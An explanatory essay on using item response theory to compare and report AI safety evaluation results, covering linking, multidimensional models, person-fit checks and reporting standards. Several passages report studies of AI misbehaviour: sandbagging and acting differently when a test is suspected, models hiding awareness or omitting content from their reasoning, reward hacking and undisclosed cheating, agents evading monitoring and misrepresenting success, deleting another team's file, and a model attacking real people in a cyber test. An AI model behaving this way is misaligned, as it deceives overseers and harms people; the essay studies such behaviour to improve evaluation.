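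On questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties explained responses about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration. The θ values also agreed with the models' average scores on the full datasets about as closely as θ values from ordinary calibration did.

They also trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. For each request, it wrote 64 candidates, and the program kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. On the test set, the average gap between the target and the predicted difficulty was 0.15 units. This figure does not measure how close the questions' actual difficulty for models was to the target. Choosing the best of 64 also favours questions whose predicted difficulty is wrong. If a team asks for very hard questions, their actual difficulty will probably be closer to average than predicted.

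Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 questions modelled on AIR-Bench and gave these and the original questions to 35 models. They calibrated all three sets together on 27 of the models, so the sets are linked by the models they share. For the other eight models, θ from either generated set correlated at 0.81 with θ from the original questions. This is encouraging, but with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.96.

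A later study, *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026), used 11 of the same datasets and allowed each model several abilities instead of one. It tested how well predicted responses to held-out questions ranked models on a given question, and how well they ranked questions by difficulty for a given model. Both rankings worked well when the new questions came from the dataset used for fitting. When the questions came from a different dataset, the ranking of models often still worked, but the ranking of questions was much closer to guessing.

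Even these results look better than is typical, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each measure, which only the best tenth of models or questions exceed. They advise against substituting predictions for direct testing.

For linking, the average error in predicted difficulty matters most. If each prediction is off by about one unit at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the average over 100 items is off by about 0.1. But if the predictor underestimates a whole suite by 0.5 units, perhaps because a new generator writes in an unfamiliar style, every model's θ will be 0.5 too low, however many items there are. A predictor that uses only the scenario would also miss anything that happens later in the conversation, including the effect of the rollout model.

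Predictions are likely to work best for new items from a familiar seed, but there the average difficulty should stay about the same anyway. For a new seed, an evaluator can use the predictions to choose a varied set of items and run a sample of them on several models from the earlier panel. Running fifty items on ten models takes only 500 responses and measures the new suite's difficulty directly.

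## When one ability number does not describe a model

Running the same models on an old suite and a new one measures the new suite's difficulty only if the items in both draw on the same tendency. The Rasch and 2PL models assume this, because they give each tested model the same θ across all items. Psychometricians call this assumption unidimensionality. A new generator can violate it by producing items that draw on a different tendency.

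Suppose two teams generate test suites from a broad description of irresponsible behaviour. One generator mostly writes harmful requests, and the other mostly writes questions that a model should admit it cannot answer. Every item has a = 1 and b = 1. Model V has a θ of 2 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for admitting ignorance, and model W has these two values reversed.

| | Failure rate on harmful requests | Failure rate on unanswerable questions | Apparent difficulty of the unanswerable questions |
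|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 27% | 73% | 2 units harder |
| Model W | 73% | 27% | 2 units easier |

The teams get a linking constant of 2 if they link their suites through V and −2 if they link them through W. Averaging the two gives zero, which is wrong for both models. No shift of scale makes the two failure rates comparable, because the suites measure different things. Running several shared models can reveal the problem, since their linking constants will differ by more than chance would explain.

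Multidimensional item response theory gives each model more than one θ. With two, the chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the item draws on each tendency, and a higher d makes the item easier. The harmful requests above have a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and d = −1. An item with a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 and the same d draws on both tendencies equally, and V and W each have a 50% chance of passing it.

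### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one θ is enough for existing safety benchmarks. Their separate calibrations gave each of 134 models eight θ values, one per benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between the eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the θ values, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. (These percentages describe the models' θ values, not their responses to individual items.)

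They chose three factors and named them after the benchmarks most closely associated with each:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

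The evidence against a single factor is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. One standard measure of fit, for which the usual threshold is 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. A comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional models directly to the item responses. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718 points, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, while the Bayesian criterion supported two dimensions. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

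They also warn that the names only summarise which benchmarks correlate, and that nobody has validated the factors as real traits. This caution is justified. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd name for what it shares with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect how string matching handles different models' phrasing.

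### What an average hides

The θ values from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusal, correlate at 0.89. Those from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlate with the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that do well on harmful requests tend to do badly on harmless ones.

Averaging scores that conflict in this way removes most of the difference between models. If two sets of θ values each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, their average has a variance of (1 + r)/2. This is 0.95 when r = 0.89, so the average keeps nearly all of the variation, but only 0.15 when r = −0.7.

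Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones. Its developer trains it to refuse more requests of both kinds, and the figures become 95% and 35%. The average is 65% both times, although users would notice a large change. If the evaluator adds a second benchmark of harmful requests with the same results, the average counts refusal twice. It then rises from 67% to 75%, and the model seems to have become safer.

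Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the models' ranking on various benchmark averages. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that refusing raised a model's score on all three benchmarks. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 random items, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their methods for choosing items produced.

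The reversed average is easier to measure, but it measures only strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate abilities where benchmarks diverge and justifying the weights in any average.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in one benchmark

A single benchmark can mix tendencies too. For *BenchMIRT* (2026), the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from Ai2's safety suite. The method had no information about which were which, but the two main dimensions it found matched reasoning and safety every time Ai2 ran the analysis.

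The table shows how models' scores on five of the safety benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. Because the direction of each dimension is arbitrary, the signs of Ai2's safety correlations are reversed here so that a positive number means safer models score higher.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Mostly harmful jailbreak prompts | 0.14 | 0.90 |
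| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Equal shares of over-refusal and safety items | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Ai2 found that results on the harmful prompts were mostly associated with safety, while results on the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning. The overall score mostly reflects safety because harmful prompts make up 89% of the benchmark. If a generator wrote equal numbers of each, the score would probably look more like XSTest's. The share of harmless prompts can change what a failure rate measures as well as how high it is.

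HarmBench also contains requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which were much less closely related to safety than its other questions. A model may do badly on BBQ because it misidentifies who did what in the question, not because it relies on stereotypes. The WMDP result confirms that a model can look safe on that test because it has little knowledge.

The dimensions depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so their analysis was less likely to separate a model's reasoning from its willingness to answer. This may be why harmless prompts appear as the opposite of strictness in their results but fall closer to reasoning in Ai2's. The two analyses also used different sets of models, and Ai2's were all released by March 2025.

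BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass a held-out question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's benchmark average. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions. The extra dimension mainly helps predict which questions a model will fail.

### A map of models and items

Even two or three dimensions can miss differences between models. Luo and colleagues used the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places models and items on a map and lowers the chance of a pass as the distance between them grows:

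P(pass) = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here β is the item's easiness, the opposite of its difficulty. The method estimates θ, β and every position on the map from the response matrix.

In the earlier example of role-play and false claims of authority, model A failed 60% of the role-play items and 20% of the authority items, and model B did the reverse. Suppose both models have θ = 2 and every item has β = 0. If A is 2.4 units from the role-play items on the map and 0.6 from the authority items, its chances of passing are σ(−0.4) = 40% and σ(1.4) = 80%. B's distances are reversed. The models' different positions on the map therefore account for their different failure rates, even though θ is the same for both.

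Luo and colleagues applied the method to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Items with the same correct answer often appeared close together. On one task, Web of Lies, the model BgGPT passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% mostly reflect the mix of answers in the test.

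This was a capability test, but a safety suite that mixes harmful and harmless requests could have the same problem. A model that refuses everything fails only the harmless items, so its failure rate equals their share of the suite.

The researchers then added a term for each model's tendency to do better on items with particular answers. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Removing this term from their scores moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the Llama model from 344th to 97th.

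The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better, so an evaluator still has to decide what the score should include. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels, such as A or B, with a ranking based on the options' text. Adjusting for the labels reduced the rank correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

In a group of 100 models, adding the map to an analysis that already allowed for tasks and answers lowered the prediction error on held-out responses in all ten trials. But a new item has no position on the map until several models have answered it, so the map cannot be used to convert a failure rate from one suite to a newly generated one.

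### Is safety an ability?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to a curve that only rises, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Their hill-shaped alternative gives each item an ideal band with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

P(pass) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The first σ is low when θ is below the band, and the second is low when θ is above it. The factor A makes the chance of passing equal 1 in the middle of the band. Increasing a for narrow bands keeps the chance near 50% at the edges. With a band from −1 to 1 and a starting value of a = 1, a model passes with near certainty at θ = 0, 57% of the time at either edge, and 7% of the time at −2 or 2.

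Models at −2 and 2 therefore have the same failure rate for opposite reasons. A developer who knows only the failure rate on a suite of such items cannot tell whether to make the model more or less cautious.

Evaluators can partly answer the objection by testing harmful and harmless requests in separate suites. If b_u is very high, the second σ is always close to 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL, so they can keep using the 2PL within each suite. The product of the two σ terms is then the chance of passing two separate items, a harmful request and a harmless one that only overly strict models refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite the objection but use the 2PL, and they in effect separate the suites by reporting OR-Bench-Hard on its own.

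Separate suites do not help when a model can fail the same item by being too cautious or not cautious enough. For example, if a user who may be at risk asks about medicine doses, a model could fail by refusing all help or by giving dangerous instructions. If θ measures the model's caution, neither a rising curve nor a falling one fits this item.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their formula on preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer without enough knowledge. They used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels of each tendency, then estimated θ from the models' answers. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the intended level and the estimate was at least 0.9. Most of the exceptions involved introversion. Adding the tendencies to a set of 18 capability measures slightly improved predictions on benchmarks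 left out of the fitting, but made no significant difference on benchmarks included in it. These results do not show how well the formula would work for behaviours such as sabotage or self-preservation.

Their method needs no reference panel, because a language model reads each item and sets its band using a written guide. This would be useful for generated suites if the bands were accurate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies and checked how well two language models agreed. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items, each with an intended band on a scale from −3 to 3, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing those bands. Both limits of GPT-5.1's band matched the intended ones exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level on 83.2%.

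An error in the same direction across a whole suite would shift every model's θ, as it would with difficulties predicted from an item's text. Two language models could also agree and both be wrong about how models will respond. Romero and colleagues did not use this comparison to estimate any model's tendencies.

### Improbable response patterns

An evaluator can also check whether the formula fits a particular model. Suppose a model with θ = 0 takes two easy items with b = −2 and two hard ones with b = 2, all with a = 1. It has a 60% chance of passing both easy items and failing both hard ones, and a 0.02% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a failure rate of 50%, and under the Rasch model both give the same θ, but the second is so improbable that θ is probably a poor description of a model that produces it.

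Person-fit statistics measure this. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the responses:

l = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

where xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. In the example, l_z is 0.7 for the likely pattern and −5.4 for the unlikely one.

They used l_z to look for what they call sandbagging. The word usually means deliberately doing badly on a test, and their online summary describes it that way. In the experiment, however, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and instruct it to behave with maximum caution, so the altered models looked safer than usual, not less capable.

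The models were tested on 196 HarmBench items. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, in others only to items in the model's weakest category of harm, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 unaltered models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Range across three wordings of the prompt |
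|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) | 80–100% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | 90–100% |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | 18–70% |

Person-fit statistics work well when a model is cautious on only some items, because it then passes items that models with its θ usually fail and fails easier ones. But if it is more cautious on every item, its responses look like those of an ordinary model with a higher θ.

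To catch uniform caution, the evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the model's θ from when it was behaving normally. The instruction raised θ by a median of 1.69 units when it applied to every item, and a 40-item test flagged 84% of those runs. Flagging a model when either of the two checks fails caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type, but it also produces more false alarms. The altered models were following a simple prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

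False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If ten models in 1,000 are selectively cautious, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag about 108 models, only nine of them selectively cautious. An unaltered model can be flagged because the judge misreads its style or because it has an unusual mix of the tendencies described above. A low l_z is therefore a reason to read the model's responses, but it does not prove that the model was behaving differently for the test.

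Comparing a model's responses with its own earlier ones can also show that a company has changed the model it offers under the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one service whose TruthfulQA responses differed on 33.6% of the items from those it gave two months earlier. They expected ordinary variation to account for differences on about 2%.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may change its behaviour without any instruction if it suspects a test, and some items look more like tests than others. Let w be the share of items on which the model suspects a test, and let δ be the change in its θ when it does. If the items otherwise have the same difficulty and discrimination, its expected failure rate is

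w × [1 − σ(a(θ + δ − b))] + (1 − w) × [1 − σ(a(θ − b))]

The table gives the rates for two invented models on items with a = 1 and b = 0.

| | Suspects a test on 10% of items | Suspects a test on 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 and δ = 2 | 46% | 16% |
| Model with θ = 1 and δ = 0 | 27% | 27% |

The models swap ranks even though the items differ only in how much they look like a test, and a single θ per model cannot account for this.

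For some recent models, w may be close to 1. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If such a model were more cautious whenever it suspected a test, it would be more cautious on nearly every item, which person-fit usually misses.

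A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. In the formula, an invariant model has δ = 0, however high w is. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became safer or by how much, so δ cannot be inferred from the figure.

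A small experiment shows how much δ can vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Each version was tested with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line | Change in log-odds |
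|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.2 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.9 |

The line made the item 1.9 units easier for Fable 5.2 but only 0.2 units easier for Fable 5.1, which is an example of differential item functioning. It widened the gap between the two models from 0.9 units to 2.7. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

The effect can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen found that agents made worse decisions in safety tests than in real use, with the largest gaps in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.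 But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

Measuring w is difficult because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that AISI found the older Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In newer tests, AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so in very long texts. Few remarks about testing are therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

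Researchers also need to decide what counts as awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes recognising that a question resembles an exam or benchmark from concluding that someone is testing the model. A user might paste in an exam question for help with homework, so a model could recognise the resemblance without having a reason to change its behaviour.

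If a model suspects a test on every item, all its responses depend on θ + δ, and no number of extra items will separate the two. The evaluator needs some items that the model takes for ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected real coding tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code to compare how often models mentioned being tested during these tasks and during evaluation scenarios. Such tasks may contain few opportunities to misbehave, but they show how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one.

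## What a safety evaluation should report

Readers who see only a failure rate cannot correct for the items, the number of attempts or the judge. The team that ran the evaluation usually has much of the information they would need. It could publish that information as ten entries, in this order:

| Entry | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | Comparing rates that measure different things | Published advice |
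| Item population and generator settings | Mistaking a change in the items for a change in the model | Published advice |
| Selection rule | Reading the rate on hand-picked hard items as the rate on all items | The argument here |
| Attempts per item, and how they are combined | Mistaking extra attempts for a less safe model | Published advice |
| Judge's error rates for each model | Counting the judge's mistakes as the model's behaviour | Partly published |
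| Item-level responses | Errors that nobody outside the team can find or correct | Partly published |
| Difficulties and discriminations, with the panel named | Comparing item values that have different zeros or units | Partly published |
| θ with its standard error | Treating a chance difference as a real one | The argument here |
| Linking method and its error | Comparing values of θ from different scales | The argument here |
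| Predicted failure rate on a named reference suite | Comparing raw rates from different suites | The argument here |

Gupta and colleagues ask Bloom's users to cite the seed. The entries for the estimand and the attempts follow from the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for a sound comparison. Their framework also separates the judge's verdict from the true success criterion, but reporting both of the judge's error rates for every model goes further. OpenAI warns that its benchmark rates do not represent average traffic. Readers cannot calculate the rate before selection from that warning, but they usually can if the report gives each item's chance of being kept.

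The entry for θ needs more than one number if the suite measures more than one tendency. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend testing whether a new benchmark measures anything that existing ones do not. For a generated suite, that means also running some of the models on an established benchmark.

### Stating the claim

The safety claim being tested determines what evidence an evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. If a developer claims that its new model cheats less than the old one, evaluators need to run both models on comparable tasks. If the developer claims that the model cheats in under 1% of real sessions, evaluators need a sample of real sessions.

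If a report doesn't state its estimand, "cheating rate" can mean several different numbers from the same experiment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed in 41.5% of runs, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier audit in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so 15.4% is the closer comparison. Using it reduces the ratio between the two studies' rates from about 120 to about 50, and differences in the models and the auditing could explain some of the remaining gap.

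The claim also has to define the behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess" and left a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. On the original prompt, the cheating rate is 100% if the engine counts as outside help and 0% if it counts as part of the model's ability. Failing to disclose the engine's use is a separate behaviour, and a team that cares about it should report its rate separately.

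### A filled-in report

Suppose a team wants to show that a new model falsely reports finished work less often than an old one. Another team has already tested the old model and put it at θ = 0.9, with a standard error of 0.3. The new model's report might look like this, with invented numbers throughout:

| Entry | New model |
|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | The new model falsely reports finished work less often than the old one. The estimand is each model's expected failure rate on the reference suite, with one attempt per item. |
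| Item population and generator settings | Published seed, software version and model versions |
| Selection rule | 30 scenarios drawn at random from 200 generated ones, plus 20 anchors from the old model's evaluation, chosen before any testing |
| Attempts | One per item |
| Judge's error rates | People labelled all 50 responses. The judge caught 19 of the 20 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of the 30 safe responses. |
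| Item-level responses | 50 transcripts with both sets of verdicts; 20 failures, or 40% |
| Difficulties and discriminations | Rasch model with a = 1 and all difficulties close to 0, from a panel of 60 named models |
| θ | 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3 |
| Linking | Mean/mean linking through the 20 anchors adds 0.8, with a standard error of 0.1, so θ = 1.2 on the old scale |
| Predicted failure rate | 27% on a reference suite whose items have a = 1 and b = 0.2 on the old scale; 95% interval 17% to 41% |

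For the last entry, the model at θ = 1.2 is 1.0 unit above the reference items, so its expected failure rate is 1 − σ(1.0), or 27%. The two standard errors combine to √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32, so the 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.58 to 1.82, which corresponds to failure rates of 41% and 17%. That 17% to 41% interval is for the expected rate. In a single run of 100 reference items, chance variation in the responses would widen the likely range to about 15% to 44%.

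The prediction is lower than the 40% the team observed because the team's items were harder than those in the reference suite. The team's items have a difficulty of 0 on the team's scale, which equals 0.8 on the old scale. The reference suite's difficulty on the old scale is 0.2.

The old model's predicted failure rate on the reference suite is 33%, so the new model looks slightly safer. But the difference in θ is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.44, so the evaluation does not establish that the new model is safer. If the old model had a 30% failure rate on an easier suite, readers who compared only that rate with the new model's 40% could have concluded that the new model was less safe.

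### Publishing the responses without leaking the items

Item-level responses let other people apply a new judge, change the weights, or look for items with unusual results. They can also show whether a company still serves the model that the team tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses to 500 chosen items from each of 16 online services and matched them to stored responses. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and correctly declined to separate two listings that appeared to be the same model.

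Some safety data is already public at this level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released the responses and scores from their panel of 192 models. Stanford's AIMS lab maintains a database of response matrices, whose *JailbreakBench* entry covers 2,001 items and 10 subjects (the test takers). The entry contains final outputs under five jailbreak methods and keeps different judges' decisions separate, so an analyst can see how much a failure rate depends on the judge.

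That entry also has limits. The final outputs alone do not show how many attempts each method took to produce them. With only ten test takers, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.63, even when a = 1 and every θ is known exactly.

Published items may end up in training data, which is a reason not to publish more. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps the benchmark items private for this reason in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. But outsiders cannot check private items for harmless requests or other mistakes, or reuse them as anchors.

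A third party could hold the anchors instead. It would run the same secret items on every company's models and publish the responses under code numbers, along with the difficulties, standard errors and linking constants. It could show each item's text to a few independent reviewers and publish the text when it retires the item. Other teams could then place their own suites on the common scale by running some of the same models.

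Secret anchors can still leak, because a company may be able to record any prompt an outsider sends to its model. The third party would need the company to agree not to keep the prompts, or would have to run the model where the company cannot log them. The third party should also replace some anchors regularly. Each replacement requires a new link, and errors accumulate across links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.2.

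Outside evaluators are starting to get the kind of access this would require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but some of the evidence will stay confidential. An organisation in this position could hold anchors in much the same way.

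The holder of the secret anchors would need to be independent of the companies it tests. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern embedded evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks evaluators to be transparent about their methods. The holder can do this and still keep the anchors secret if it publishes everything except the text of the items still in use.

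### From a predicted rate to actual harm

A government or company deciding whether to release a model cares about how much harm the model will do, and θ does not measure that. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, one threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. No value of θ on a set of harmful requests corresponds to that threshold. A model that refuses most of the requests could still be dangerous if its few answers are helpful enough.

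Even the frequency of failures in ordinary use depends on what users ask. Suppose the new model, at θ = 1.2, receives ordinary requests with b = −6 and attacks with b = 1, all with a = 1. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the model fails about 1,200 times in a million conversations. If one in 100 is an attack, it fails about 5,200 times, although θ is the same. The calculation relies on the Rasch formula for requests far easier than any in the test, where a small misfit could change the answer a lot.

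A predicted rate on a reference suite is therefore useful for comparing models, but it cannot replace a sample of real use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly note that their short tests can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

Sometimes researchers can measure the real rate directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success about as often. If the sessions are independent, the 95% margin of error from sampling is only about ±0.3 percentage points. The rates could be different for a new model or a different group of users. To study very rare harms, researchers still need tests that make failures more likely.

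### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The reward hacking test in the Frontier Hazard Tracker covers several of the ten entries. Gray Swan defines its rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists results for 20 models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

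The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because every model faces the same scenarios, we can conclude without linking that Astra cheated less than Flash on this test. Small differences are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Turning these rates into distances on a θ scale would be harder. If all the scenarios were equally difficult and had a = 1, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 5.3 units apart. But Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from one cheating run out of five in a single scenario. One more such run would double Astra's rate and reduce the distance by 0.7 units. Measuring the top of the ranking more precisely requires harder scenarios, as with the saturated benchmarks discussed earlier.

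The data is free to reuse and, according to Faisal, broken down by model and environment. That is less detailed than a full response matrix, but outsiders can use it to check whether the ranking of two models reverses between environments. These cheating rates are still not on the same scale as those from the cybersecurity tasks, because the items and the definitions of cheating are different.

The tracker also shows why the number of attempts should appear beside the rate. Gray Swan labels its chemical and biological results as the chance of a break in one attempt. For a separate test of prompt injection, Faisal writes that attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". This could mean that 94.3% of individual attempts worked, or that 94.3% of attacks worked at least once in 15 tries. In the second case, the success rate per attempt could be as low as 17%.

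Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. To hold secret anchors under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, it would have to show that those sales were not significant business.

### Anthropic's system cards

In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic specifies that the results come from the final version with its safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. For the automated biology tests, Anthropic instead ran several versions from different points in training, including one without harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

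Reporting the highest score across a model's versions is sensible for a risk assessment, since overestimating a dangerous capability is better than missing it. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of scores. If five versions have the same true score and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A reader comparing maximum scores from two system cards therefore needs to know how many versions of each model were tested.

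Anthropic's main test for misaligned behaviour is its automated behavioural audit, in which one model investigates another in simulated scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. A separate judge model scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Like Petri's auditor, the investigator adapts to each model, so two models can be given different test items even when they start from the same description.

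In a later card, Anthropic uses this audit to rank models, describing Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour and an improvement on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Sampling error is probably a minor concern with 2,300 sessions. For a behaviour that appears in 5% of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.1 percentage points, even if the two sessions from each description have a correlation of 0.5. The investigator matters more because it adapts to each model, which can hide differences in safety.

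When an evaluation compares models by their average scores, the most useful addition would be the scores for each scenario description, along with the versions of the investigator and the judge. An analyst could then treat each description as a test item and compare the models pair by pair, though the result would hold only for that investigator.

Outsiders can audit reporting without running the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability.

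### When a simpler test is enough

Calibration requires many responses for a one-off evaluation. In the filled-in example, each of the 60 models in the panel had to answer 50 items, so the team needed 3,000 responses before learning anything about the new model. Running the old and new models on the same 100 items would have taken only 200.

Suppose the old model alone fails 24 of those items and the new model alone fails 9. The new model's failure rate is 15 percentage points lower, with a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.4% of the time. Under the Rasch model, the ratio of 24 to 9 puts the new model about 1.0 unit above the old one, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7.

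A paired comparison doesn't need a panel, a linking constant or a value of θ. It still needs the other entries, because selection, extra attempts or a judge that treats the models differently would bias it too. It also requires access to both models, so a team that expects to make comparisons two years from now should save anchors and responses now, or use models with downloadable weights.

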